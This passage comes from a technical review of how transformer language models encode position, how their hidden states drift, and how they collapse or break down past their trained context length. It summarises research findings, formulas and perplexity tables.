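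Position gets in even without a fixed marker. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, studied a transformer reduced to attention, normalisation and the causal mask, with no learned weights and no position encoding. Suppose its input vectors have length 1 and are unrelated to each other on average. In the first layer, token $i$ (now counting from 1) gives itself the weight $e/(e+i-1)$, splits the rest equally among the earlier tokens, and adds the result to its own vector. The typical length of its new state is

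$$h(i) = \frac{\sqrt{(2e+i-1)^2 + (i-1)}}{e+i-1},$$

which is 2 for the first token, 1.26 for the tenth and 1.03 for the hundredth. An early token gets much of its own vector back from attention. A late one gets an average of many unrelated vectors, which nearly cancel out.

The next layer's normalisation removes the difference in vector length, but the directions still encode position. Kim and colleagues proved that a query in the second layer gives nearer keys higher scores, much as a position encoding would. The scores also depend on where the two tokens are in the text. By their formula, the score between neighbouring tokens falls from 0.15 at the start to 0.02 around position 100. The pattern was much stronger in a 1.5-billion-parameter model they trained without position encoding, so learned weights amplify it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, they found that the causal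 mask distorts RoPE's relative scores, making them depend on absolute position.

An older result gives the size of the effect in an untrained network. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, fed random vectors to a randomly initialised transformer without position encodings. They showed that each channel of the attention output at position $m$ has a mean of zero and a variance of

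$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m},$$

where $d$ is the number of channels in the state and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. A small classifier could read positions from this network's states in sequences of 512 tokens. After training on web text, the lowest layer still followed the $1/m$ pattern closely, while higher layers departed from it.

Both effects are largest at the start of a text and fade smoothly. The variance halves between positions 4,096 and 8,192, but by then it is less than a thousandth of its value at the first token. The mask alone therefore does not explain a sudden change at the trained length.

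Stacking attention layers also increases the influence of early tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that token $j$'s contribution to token $i$ after many layers grows with the number of routes through the layers connecting them, and there are more routes to distant tokens than to near ones. RoPE's slowly rotating dimension pairs counteract this by damping attention at long distances, but much more weakly than an explicit distance penalty would.

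Some recent designs add another way for position to enter the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 (2026) keeps keys and values in one compressed store. *RoVE* (2026) explains that position then leaks from the keys into the values, which would carry it into the residual stream. DeepSeek corrects for this by rotating the head's output back, so that only the offset between the attending and attended tokens remains.

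### How much position leaks into attention scores

Ruscio and colleagues, who traced one part of the dependence to the growing softmax denominator, measured it by fitting each head's attention scores $s_{ij}$ twice. The first fit has a separate free value for every offset $i-j$, and the second adds the positions $i$ and $j$ as further predictors. The *leakage* is the gain in explained variance:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{offset},\,i,\,j} - R^2_{\text{offset}} .$$

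Fitting a separate value for every offset matters because RoPE's contribution to an attention score is a sum of cosines. A straight-line fit would miss most of that contribution and wrongly attribute the missed part to absolute position.

The table shows the average over all heads, with and without the causal mask.

| Model | Leakage, first five tokens | Same, without the mask | Share due to the mask | Leakage, positions 200–255 |
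|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.254 | 0.050 | 80% | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.296 | 0.114 | 62% | 0.003 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.313 | 0.161 | 49% | 0.003 |

They trace much of what remains without the mask to the first token. In eight prompts with the same opening marker, the marker's state was identical to the last digit at every layer they measured. Its norm in Llama-3.2-3B was 1.13 at the embedding, 19.9 after the first layer, about 594 from layer 5 to layer 20, and 248 after the last layer. In Mistral-7B it was about 265 through the middle layers. Both middle-layer norms are about 14 times the typical norm at later positions. Heads that attend strongly to the marker therefore write nearly the same vector for every text. Qwen2.5 has no opening marker, so the output of heads that attend strongly to the first token varies with the first word. In one head, the identity of that word explained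 91% of the variance in the main component of the output.

The percentages in the table are rough estimates. The regression uses attention scores from before the softmax, so a growing softmax denominator can affect it only by changing the hidden states that later layers read. Removing the mask also lets the first token attend to the whole text, so its state is no longer fixed. In the run without the mask, replacing the marker's embedding with that of a random token removed 40% of the leakage at the first five positions of Llama-3.2-3B, but this figure may not carry over to normal operation. Ruscio and colleagues treat the two parts as only approximately additive.

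No single direction accounts for the leakage. When the direction that best predicts position was removed from the states of Llama-3.2-1B, average leakage fell by 3%, whereas switching off 52 randomly chosen heads lowered it by 17%. Deleting one direction is therefore unlikely to remove much position information from activations.

Across texts of different lengths, average leakage was flat up to about 80 tokens and then fell roughly as the inverse square root of length. The longest texts had 768 tokens, far below the trained context length, so the measurements cannot show what happens at that limit.

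### Positional vectors

The founding study of the edge itself is older. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, split every hidden state into a part that depends only on position and a remainder. Let $h_{l,t}^s$ be the state of text $s$ at layer $l$ and position $t$. The *positional vector* is its average over $N$ texts, and the *semantic vector* is what is left:

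$$p_{l,t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} h_{l,t}^{s}, \qquad c_{l,t}^{s} = h_{l,t}^{s} - p_{l,t} .$$

They split the positional vector again, into its mean over the $C$ positions of the trained length and an offset from that mean, which they call the *positional basis*:

$$u_l = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{t=1}^{C} p_{l,t}, \qquad m_{l,t} = p_{l,t} - u_l .$$

The averages came from about 32,000 samples of web-scale training text, all with the same number of tokens. If the lengths varied, only the longest documents would reach the late positions, and the averages there would reflect the kind of document as well as the position.

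The mean-based decomposition detects only shifts in the average. In the random network that Chi and colleagues analysed, the attention output averages zero at every position, so the decomposition would find no positional signal in it, although a classifier can recover the position. Any positional signal that doesn't appear in the mean ends up in the "semantic" remainder.

Dong and colleagues built six models that differ only in how they handle position by continuing to train TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. One variant kept RoPE, one had no position encoding, and one used ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each attention score. The other three let each token attend only to a recent window: 512 tokens with RoPE, 512 tokens without position encoding, and 80 tokens without position encoding.

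After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive positional vectors, and all later ones looked alike. By layer 7 the vectors were spread evenly over the whole sequence. The paper attributes the first-layer pattern to uneven attention. If the average value is the same at every position, a head that attends equally to all tokens has the same average output everywhere. But heads attend more to some values than to others. The first token can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and after a few tokens there is nearly always a value that the head attends to strongly, so the average output stops changing much.

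In the window models, each additional layer gave distinctive vectors to about 512 more positions, the length of one window. The positional signal therefore spreads outward from the start of the text layer by layer.

### What the first four tokens hold in place

If later positions get their positional vectors from the first few tokens, altering those tokens should disturb the vectors at all later positions. Dong and colleagues removed different parts of the values that the first four tokens supply to attention and measured the effect on perplexity and on the positional vectors after position 256. For comparison, they did the same to the remaining tokens up to position 256. The table gives the perplexities, including those for three larger models they did not train.

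| Model | Unmodified | No values from the first four tokens | No positional basis in the first four | No positional basis in later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama variant, RoPE | 6.06 | 11.98 | over 1,000 | 6.11 |
| TinyLlama variant, no encoding | 7.56 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 10.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.74 | 16.27 | over 1,000 | 6.60 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 8.03 | over 1,000 | 6.52 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 217 | 7.98 |

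In the RoPE variant, removing the positional basis of the first four tokens reduced the cosine similarity between later positional vectors and the originals to 0.17. Removing the semantic part of the same tokens left the similarity at 0.997 and raised perplexity only to 6.63.

Deleting only the positional basis does far more damage than deleting the whole value, probably because of the attention sink. A sink normally adds very little to the residual stream, so deleting its value changes little. Deleting only the basis leaves the mean vector $u_l$, which is typical of ordinary tokens. Every head that puts most of its weight on the first token then adds that vector to every state.

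Semantic content in the first tokens mattered more in some of the larger models. Removing it raised perplexity to 17.6 in Llama 3 8B and 42.3 in Yi-9B, but only to 8.1 in Qwen1.5-7B. The finding from the small variants, that the opening tokens supply only positional information, therefore holds only partly in larger models.

Positional vectors also affect attention directly. When Dong and colleagues subtracted them from the queries and keys of the small models, the attention sinks largely disappeared. Attention also stopped declining with distance, even in the RoPE variant. So the decline usually attributed to RoPE's rotation depends partly on the hidden states.

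### Past the trained length

The six variants then processed 8,192 tokens, four times their trained length. For each position past 2,048, Dong and colleagues looked for the most similar positional vector within the trained range. In four variants, the similarity dropped quickly and perplexity rose sharply. On a set of books, the RoPE variant's perplexity rose from 10.17 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096.

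The other two, the 80-token window and the 512-token window with RoPE, kept both their positional vectors and their perplexity stable. TinyLlama has 22 layers, and information can travel at most one window per layer, so with an 80-token window the start of the text cannot influence anything beyond position 1,760. Every later position has the same positional vector, which already occurred in training at 2,048 tokens. With a 512-token window, the limit is 11,264, so new vectors keep appearing throughout the test. The 512-token model without position encoding failed, with a perplexity of 714 at 4,096 tokens. The RoPE version has the same limit but stayed stable, perhaps because the rotation means it doesn't need to build up position in its states.

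Larger models drifted as well when run at twice their trained length:

| Model | Trained length | Perplexity at trained length | Perplexity at twice that | Best similarity to a trained positional vector | Attention score of the first tokens, within trained length | Same, from 1.5 to 2 times trained length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8,192 | 6.74 | over 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.467 | 0.005 |
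| Yi-9B | 4,096 | 7.08 | 103 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.056 |
| Small model, no encoding | 2,048 | 11.75 | 351 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.0006 |

The small model in the last row was trained from scratch to check that the results did not come from TinyLlama's earlier training with RoPE. The collapse of the sink in Llama 3 agrees with what Wertheimer and colleagues measured in the instruction-tuned version. However, lower similarity does not always mean a larger rise in perplexity, since Yi-9B had the lowest similarity and the smallest rise.

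The 16,384-token run of Llama 3 8B appears to be the longest published measurement of average hidden states by position in a large model. Few, if any, comparable measurements of means or norms reach tens of thousands of tokens, and studies from 2025 and 2026 of how states vary with position have mostly used texts of about a thousand tokens or fewer.

A correlation between drifting vectors and rising perplexity leaves the direction of cause open, since any failure of attention would also move the average state. Dong and colleagues have one experiment that comes close to settling it, for the variant without position encoding. At the output of layer 4 they subtracted the positional vector of each token after the first four and added a substitute, which they made by stretching the vectors from the trained range over a longer text and multiplying them by a constant $\alpha$:

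$$\hat h_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - p_{l,t} + \alpha\,\hat p_{l,t} .$$

The substitute is the same for every text, so it adds no information about content. Perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell from over 1,000 to 15.6, compared with 11.9 for the unmodified model at 2,048. With a longer stretch, perplexity was 73.8 at 8,192 tokens. In the model trained from scratch, the same method lowered perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 110.7 to 29.5. A wrong average at one early layer therefore causes most of the failure at twice the trained length in these models. The experiment doesn't carry over directly to RoPE models, where unseen angles would still corrupt the attention scores in every later layer.

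### What context extension does to the vectors

Dynamic NTK scaling, which slows the rotations as the input grows, lowered the RoPE variant's perplexity on books at 4,096 tokens from over 1,000 to 10.45. To see how it changes the positional vectors, Dong and colleagues matched each position in the extended run to the position in the unmodified run with the most similar vector. The *effective interpolation ratio* is the last extended position that matches the end of the trained range, divided by the trained length.

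After a twofold extension, the ratio of new to original positions was 2.05, which moved the end of the trained range to about position 4,200. A token at position 3,000 then had roughly the average state that position 1,460 had before. The extended vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to their closest originals, and perplexity on the training corpus did not change. After a fourfold extension, the ratio was 3.75, the similarity was 0.96, and perplexity rose by 0.76.

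In the variant without position encoding, sharper attention had a similar effect. Multiplying all attention scores by 1.2 gave a ratio of 2.56 at twice the trained length and a perplexity of 8.95. Multiplying only the scores between the first tokens and the others gave a ratio of 2.38, closer to the intended 2, but a higher perplexity of 9.82. So changing how strongly later tokens attend to the first few is enough to stretch the vectors across a longer text, which fits the idea that the opening tokens anchor the rest.

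The paper acknowledges its main limits. Most of the models it studies were trained for the paper and are small, and the mainstream models that could be added all use RoPE. The extension methods were tested only on the models trained for the paper. Another limit is that a hidden state can be unusual even when the average state at its position is familiar. A token at position 3,000 may have a familiar positional vector while its 3,000 tokens of context make the rest of its state unusual.

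### Change in the content of the states

That remainder changes with position even well within the trained length, because later tokens have more text behind them. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of the states at each position across many texts in two pretrained models. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the states, and it rose steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant in artificial data with the same general statistics but no change over time. The 500 preceding states explained up to 80% of the variance of a token's state.

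A preliminary forum post, *the residual stream has a geometry of time*, suggests that some of the shared content reflects properties of the whole document, such as its register, formatting or source. It identifies directions in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, along which the state changes slowly from token to token. About 31 directions account for 80% of the persistence, and they seem to track these document-wide properties. Shuffling the tokens within each document reduced the persistence of the slowest directions from 17 tokens to 1, so the persistence depends on token order and not only on vocabulary. The post covers only this layer and model, on documents of 1,024 tokens.

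Both effects are normal, but they mean that the distribution of states at position 20,000 should have a different shape from the one at position 200, even in a model trained on both positions. The mean state would show little of this difference. Beyond the trained length, the content of the states can also be wrong. *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) found that noise from distant text affects the representations of RoPE models too strongly at lengths not used in training. Transformers with ALiBi relied mostly on nearby text, and hybrids of attention and recurrent layers handled the whole context better.

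### Norm against direction

A state can drift by getting longer or by turning, and for the model itself the two are not equally serious. Most current models normalise the state before each block reads it:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathcal{F}_{\ell}\big(\text{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})\big) .$$

Doubling $h_{\ell-1}$ leaves the input to $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ unchanged. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that the computation depends far more on a state's direction than on its scale. Scale still has an indirect effect, because the block adds its output to the unnormalised state, which makes a longer state harder for later layers to turn. An output of length 10 at right angles to a state of length 100 turns it by 5.7 degrees, but it turns a state of length 200 by only 2.9 degrees.

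Reports of exploding activations are hard to interpret. *Mesa-Extrapolation* (2024) found that the range of hidden-state values shifts markedly once the input exceeds the effective window, and that extension methods suppress the shift. The paper infers that the values have to stay below some threshold for the model to work. But the first token of Llama-3.2-3B has a norm of about 594 in ordinary use and does no harm, so size alone cannot be the problem. When a few channels grow much faster than the others, the hidden state also changes direction, and the range of values does not show whether the change in size or the change in direction matters.

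One recent study separated them by experiment, though in a very different kind of model. Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, trained networks to predict a label for a row of a table from labelled example rows. The networks use linear attention, which has no softmax. Each layer keeps a running matrix

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top ,$$

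where $\phi$ is a fixed function, and reads its output from $S_t$. In the causal version each row sees only the matrix built so far. In the non-causal version, all rows read the final matrix. After training on tables of at most 1,000 rows, the causal version got worse on longer ones, while the non-causal version kept its accuracy.

In the causal version, the norms of the matrices in different layers drifted apart as the table grew. To test whether this caused the failure, Schnurr and colleagues retrained the model with each layer's matrix scaled to a fixed norm, but the degradation barely changed. They then measured the cosine similarity between each matrix and its value at 1,000 rows. In the non-causal version, the similarity stayed close to 1. In the causal version, it fell steadily with length, most of all in the deeper layers, and accuracy fell with it.

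The result rules out norm as a sufficient explanation for that model. It doesn't prove that turning is the cause, since nobody turned the matrices back to test whether accuracy recovered. The setup also differs greatly from language models. The inputs are table rows whose order carries no meaning, and the networks have 12.5 million parameters and no position encoding. The drifting object is a matrix that accumulates over the whole input, whereas a residual stream has a separate vector for each token.

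For language models, the nearest evidence is again from Dong and colleagues. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the drop to 0.30 in Llama 3 8B is a change of direction. Their repair at layer 4 replaces the direction of the average state and adjusts its length. Both models they repaired needed the stretched directions, but the chosen lengths differed, with $\alpha$ at 1.1 to 1.3 in the TinyLlama variant and 0.8 in the model trained from scratch.

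## Representation collapse and degenerate output past the trained length

When an unmodified model runs past its trained length, its predictions often fail within a few thousand tokens, and people commonly call this collapse. Theorists use the same word for a gradual process in which the last token's state loses detail as the input grows, even well within the trained length. This gradual loss explains little of the sudden failure.

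### Two inputs with almost the same state

A language model predicts the next token from the final state of the last token alone. If two inputs give that token nearly the same state, the model has to give nearly the same answer to both. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that this happens for certain pairs of long inputs. Take a text of $n$ tokens and a second text that repeats the last token once more. Assume that all states stay within fixed bounds and that the effect of position on attention scores fades to zero with distance. Then, for any margin $\epsilon > 0$, a long enough text gives

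$$\lVert h_n - h^*_{n+1} \rVert_1 < \epsilon ,$$

where $h_n$ and $h^*_{n+1}$ are the last tokens' final states in the shorter and the longer text. This is *representational collapse*.

The proof starts in the first layer. The two last tokens are identical, so they enter it with the same vector. If the value vectors have length 1, the attention outputs differ by at most

$$\sum_{i \le n} \lvert \alpha_i - \alpha^*_i \rvert + \alpha^*_{n+1} ,$$

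where $\alpha$ and $\alpha^*$ are the last token's attention weights in the two texts. The final term is the weight on the extra token, which shrinks towards zero as the text grows because the scores are bounded. The sum measures how much the weights on the shared tokens change. The extra token pushes each of them one position further back, which hardly matters for distant tokens if the effect of position fades. The same argument then applies to every later layer.

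The repeated token is essential because, when texts differ only in their last token, the residual connection can carry the difference through to the end. Informal summaries, including the one in Lee's *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), describe this case instead.

The assumption about position is doubtful for RoPE, whose fastest pair of dimensions rotates one radian per token at any distance. Barbero and colleagues give an example in which the attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one text and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other. The absolute differences between the two sets of attention weights then sum to about 0.92, however long the texts are. They acknowledge the gap and leave a precise treatment of RoPE to future work. In an untrained one-layer network with random queries, keys and values, the states converged at similar lengths with RoPE, ALiBi, absolute positions and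 no position encoding.

This uncertainty matters less in a long run of identical tokens, because moving attention weight from one copy to another leaves the average of their values unchanged, at least in the first layer.

### The role of numerical precision

In exact arithmetic, two very close states are still different, and a later layer could in principle amplify the difference. Computers round, so the difference can vanish entirely. Suppose that a head attends equally to an opening marker and $n$ copies of the digit 1, and that in one channel the marker's value is 2 and each digit's value is 1. The head's output is $1 + 1/(n+1)$, and adding another digit changes it by

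$$\frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)} .$$

The gap between the head's outputs for neighbouring counts is 0.0076 at 10 digits and 0.0004 at 50. Near 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so some neighbouring counts round to the same number after just over a dozen digits. With 32-bit numbers, this starts at around 2,900 digits. A real model has many channels and heads with sharper attention, so it can keep counts distinct at greater lengths than this head can.

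Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by comparing the last token's state for a sequence of ones with its state after adding another one. The difference fell close to machine precision at about 50 digits. With random digits, it shrank more slowly. When they asked the model to copy a long string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. They expect the collapse to start at shorter lengths in quantised models, which use lower-precision numbers to save computation.

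### Counting and copying

If two counts give the same rounded state, the model must get at least one of them wrong. Barbero and colleagues tested this prediction on Gemini 1.5. They asked it to add up a string of ones, count the ones in a string of ones, count the ones in a string where 70% of the digits were ones, and count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Its performance worsened quickly with length. For sums of 100 or more ones it often answered "100", which suggests it was estimating rather than counting.

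Softmax normalisation adds to the difficulty because it makes attention weights sum to 1, so attention captures proportions better than totals. For example, a transformer with neither a causal mask nor position encoding computes the same hidden state for every 1 in "10" and "1100", and likewise for every 0.

In the simpler copying test, Gemini 1.5 had to name the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, or the first digit of a string of ones beginning with a zero. At about 300 digits, it began answering "one" when asked for the last digit. Naming the first digit was considerably easier.

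These failures occurred at a few hundred digits in a model with a million-token window, so they are not caused by running past the trained length. Not all of them show that information was lost. A hint that the answer was not necessarily a 1 helped Gemini considerably, so the zero must still have been available in the states of earlier tokens. The copying task falls outside the collapse theorem, because the strings end in a different digit.

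### Over-squashing

A second theorem by Barbero and colleagues is closer to the copying result. It limits how much the last token's final state can change when one input token changes, by adding up the attention along every route between the two. The later work on attention sinks uses a bound of the same form. In a three-layer model, a token 100 positions before the end has 5,151 routes to the final state, while the last token has one. Information from many tokens must fit into one vector of fixed size, a problem known as *over-squashing*, and late tokens have the fewest routes into that vector. In the limit of infinitely many layers with identical attention, and under particular assumptions about normalisation, only the first token still affects the output.

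Like the later bound, this one treats the attention weights as fixed. It therefore leaves out the queries and keys, as *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) points out. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) extends the bound to any two tokens at any two layers and allows the attention pattern to change between layers. These are upper bounds, so they can show that a token's influence must be small, but a token with many routes may still have little influence.

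In the review, Lee connects the theorem with several known fixes. For example, adding blank "pause" tokens after the input works better than adding them before it, and Lee suggests this is because the pause tokens give late tokens more routes to the output. The explanation is plausible, but the review includes no measurements to test it.

### Later tests

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, seem to contradict the collapse result. They proved that, for almost all weights, different prompts always give the last token different states, and that training by gradient descent preserves this property. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and the smallest distances were far above their collision threshold of $10^{-6}$.

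The two theorems are compatible. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the states are never equal in exact arithmetic, whereas collapse means that the states become too close for the model to use the difference. Their proof also treats quantisation as an exception. They compared a large set of prompts, while the collapse theorem concerns specially chosen pairs, so the two experiments need not agree.

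*Rep2Text* (2025) trained a separate adapter for each input length to reconstruct the input text from a single hidden state, the last token's state at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. The recovered text scored roughly 0.60 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, for 8-token inputs but only 0.36 for 64-token inputs. With Llama-3.2-3B, the score fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at both 128 and 256, while measures of meaning and topic held up much better. Exact wording therefore becomes hard to recover before meaning and topic do. But the adapter has limits, so a low score does not prove that the state lacks the information.

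Newer models also decline gradually in behavioural tests. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, on tasks whose difficulty stayed fixed as the input grew. Performance fell with length in every experiment, even when the model only had to copy a series of repeated words. But when the task was to find one planted fact, its position made no notable difference across the 11 positions tested, which does not fit well with the prediction that late tokens are at a disadvantage. The study did not examine hidden states, and its longest Qwen3 runs relied on YaRN, so the decline cannot be attributed to representational collapse from these results.

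### The breakdown past the trained length

An unmodified model run beyond its trained length fails much faster. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PSC*, measured perplexity on ten long documents from a collection of mathematical text. They tested the original Mistral 7B, a 2023 model with a window of 8,192 tokens, and a version they extended to 32,768 tokens with YaRN and light fine-tuning. The third column converts the unmodified model's perplexity into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

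| Input length (tokens) | Perplexity, unmodified | Typical probability of the correct token | Perplexity, extended and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.23 | 45% | 2.42 |
| 8,192 | 2.09 | 48% | 2.25 |
| 12,288 | 4.60 | 22% | 2.20 |
| 16,384 | 26.25 | 4% | 2.17 |
| 20,480 | 79.97 | 1% | 2.15 |
| 24,576 to 32,768 | over 100 | under 1% | 2.13 to 2.14 |

More context helps the unmodified model up to 8,192 tokens. Its perplexity more than doubles at 1.5 times that length and is more than twelve times as high at twice that length.

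Llama 2 degrades faster on books. The 7B model's perplexity was 7.71 at its trained length of 4,096 tokens, 39.21 at 6,144 and over 100 at 8,192. The 13B model's perplexity was 6.91 at 4,096 tokens and 48.98 at 6,144. In ten trials at each length, Llama 2 7B's accuracy at finding a passkey dropped to zero as soon as the input exceeded the trained length.

Representational collapse cannot be the main cause of the breakdown, because the breakdown moves when the trained length moves. Two versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned for 32,768 tokens, one from Together and one built with LongLoRA, had perplexities of 2.11 and 2.16 at that length and over 100 at 65,536 tokens. A third version, extended to 65,536 tokens with YaRN and fine-tuning, had a perplexity of 2.08 at that length. In the Mistral comparison at 16,384 tokens, both models have the same basic architecture and attend to the same number of tokens,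 yet one has a perplexity of 26.25 and the other 2.17.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could in principle have taught the models to resist collapse. But Zhu and colleagues also ran Llama 2 7B with position interpolation and no fine-tuning. This lowered perplexity at 8,192 tokens from over 100 to 14.76, without sharpening attention. Slower rotation alone therefore removes most of the failure, even though the collapse theorem applies however fast the rotary pairs turn, provided that the effect of position fades.

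The timing also doesn't fit collapse theory, which predicts a smooth change as the input grows and gives no special role to the trained length. The change would be similar to the earlier example, where the attention weight of a token that scores 8 above all the others falls only from 27% to 20% as the input grows from 8,192 to 12,288 tokens. The theory also works best on repeated tokens, while Zhu and colleagues used ordinary documents. Collapse could still add to the damage, since a head that loses its sink mixes in many unrelated values, which tends to make the states more alike.

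### What the model writes

Papers on direct extrapolation mostly report scores and rarely print the text the model generates. Perplexity does not show what that text looks like, because it measures how well the model predicts text it did not generate. A model that repeats one word and a model that produces random words can have equally high perplexity.

The clearest measured link between repetition and hidden states comes from early training rather than from running past the trained length. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) used 100 science questions to test checkpoints from the first training steps of Pythia, a family of open models. Within a few steps, the average cosine similarity between states in the last layer rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9. For many prompts, the output was one token repeated, such as a line break. The paper calls the rise in similarity "representation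 collapse", but the states of many tokens becoming parallel is closer to what this report calls rank collapse.

The connection makes sense because nearly parallel final states give nearly the same predictions, so a model that always picks the most likely token will tend to pick the same one again. The same thing might happen past the trained length, but it might not. Dong and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's average states moved far from those at trained positions, but this doesn't show whether the states of different tokens also moved closer together. Measuring the cosine similarity between tokens' states in a failing run, alongside samples of its output, would help settle this.

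A model can produce strange output before reaching its context limit. In tests by Hong and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro began producing random characters at about 500 to 750 words of input, far inside its window, according to a summary on the blog Tensaku.

### When short training is enough

Some models do work on inputs longer than those in training. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that this is possible when each prediction depends on a small, fixed number $k$ of earlier tokens. In their model of text, $k$ relevant tokens sit among unrelated ones, which are drawn at random. Their idealised transformer scores whole sets of $k$ tokens at once:

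$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \frac{e^{g_0(S,\,x_S)}}{\sum_{S'} e^{g_0(S',\,x_{S'})}}\; g_1(x_S) .$$

Here $S$ runs over all sets of $k$ positions, $g_0$ scores each set, and $g_1$ gives a prediction based on the set's tokens. With $k = 1$, this is an ordinary attention head with a fixed query.

The theorem needs several conditions. The scores must depend only on relative positions and must be minus infinity for any set whose tokens lie more than a fixed distance apart, a condition called *locality*. Some function in the class must have an error of at most $\delta$ at every length, and the relevant tokens must not appear in very different places in longer texts. A model with the lowest possible error on lengths up to $L$ then has an error at the longer length $L'$ of at most

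$$\eta_L\,\eta_{L'}\,L\,L'^2\,\delta ,$$

where each $\eta$ measures how much the placement of the relevant tokens varies. Golowich and colleagues show that generalisation can fail if any one of the main assumptions is missing.

The bound is very loose. In a simple case that Golowich and colleagues describe, $\eta_L = L$, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens multiplies $\delta$ by $8 \times 10^{15}$. The guarantee is then useful only if the function is almost perfect. They did not try to tighten the bound, and the result is more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for predicting error.

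The experiments support the role of $k$. Small transformers were trained on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens containing markers and bits to report whether the sum of the bits after $k$ special markers was odd or even. Models trained with $k$ up to 8 stayed almost perfect on sequences of up to 500 tokens. Models trained with $k$ up to 10 or 12 did well at the trained lengths, but got worse on longer sequences as $k$ increased. When a test used more relevant bits than training had, accuracy fell quickly even at the trained lengths.

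Ordinary text seems to be sparse in a similar way. Golowich and colleagues trained a language model on 64-token sequences and tested it on 128 tokens. Perplexity fell from 17.59 at 64 tokens to 14.74 at 128, so the model used the extra text. A model trained on 128 tokens reached 14.49. For each prediction, they hid all distant tokens except the five that helped most, and this recovered roughly the whole gain. They chose the five by their effect on the probability of the correct answer, so the test is biased towards finding helpful tokens. The pattern also held when one model chose the tokens and another made the prediction, so it is less likely to be specific to one model. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that five tokens from the middle of a text worked better than 200 in passkey retrieval.

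Both the parity models and the 64-token language model used PoSE, a training method that splits a short sequence into two pieces and leaves a random gap between their position numbers. Training therefore included long offsets, although no training sequence contained that many tokens, so these experiments do not show that an unmodified RoPE model can extrapolate.

Sparsity of the text is thus not enough, since Mistral 7B broke down on ordinary documents. Of the theorem's conditions, locality is the most likely to have failed. A softmax head never gives a distant token a weight of exactly zero, and past the trained length RoPE can raise that token's score. Dong and colleagues' variant with an 80-token window satisfies locality in each layer by construction, and its perplexity stayed stable at four times its trained length. The window that provides this stability also prevents any head from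 directly using a fact more than 80 tokens back.

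## Measuring how far long-context activations lie from the training distribution

Any claim that activations drift on long inputs depends on the reference set and on the measure used to compare the activations with it. The right reference set depends on whether the question is about the model or about a probe fitted to it. The choice of measure matters as much, because some measures miss large changes and others show a large shift when no state has changed.

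### Shift of the mean

The most direct measure subtracts the average reference state from the average long-input state. Dividing by the standard deviation $s_k$ of each channel $k$ in the reference set puts all channels on one scale:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{\hat\mu^{\text{long}}_k - \hat\mu^{\text{ref}}_k}{s_k} .$$

The result is a vector, so it gives both the size and the direction of the shift. The direction determines whether a probe's scores change. The measure cannot detect changes that keep the average the same, such as states spreading further apart.

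Sampling noise adds up over thousands of channels. With 100 independent tokens in each set, each channel's average is typically off by about 0.1 standard deviations. Over 4,096 channels, the measured difference between the two averages then has a length of about 9 even if the true averages are identical, while a real shift of 0.1 standard deviations in every channel has a length of 6.4. With 10,000 tokens per set, the noise falls to 0.9. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so they count as fewer independent samples.

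Massive activations can also make the average hidden state appear to shift with text length when no token's state has changed. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in one channel and every other token has a value of 1, the channel's average is 8.8 over a text of 128 tokens and 1.1 over a text of 8,192. Averaging each position separately avoids this.

### Cosine similarity to the nearest positional vector

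Dong and colleagues measured the similarity between each late positional vector and its closest match in the trained range, and got 0.30 for Llama 3 8B. Low similarity is strong evidence of drift, but high similarity is only weak evidence against it.

Suppose that all positional vectors share a component of length 10 and that position adds a component of length 1 at right angles to it. Two vectors whose position components point in opposite directions still have a cosine similarity of

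$$\frac{100 - 1}{100 + 1} = 0.98 .$$

Subtracting the shared component first gives the correct answer, $-1$. Taking the best match among thousands of trained positions also raises the number. The measure uses only averages, so it gives no information about individual tokens.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance applies to single states. It uses the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the reference set:

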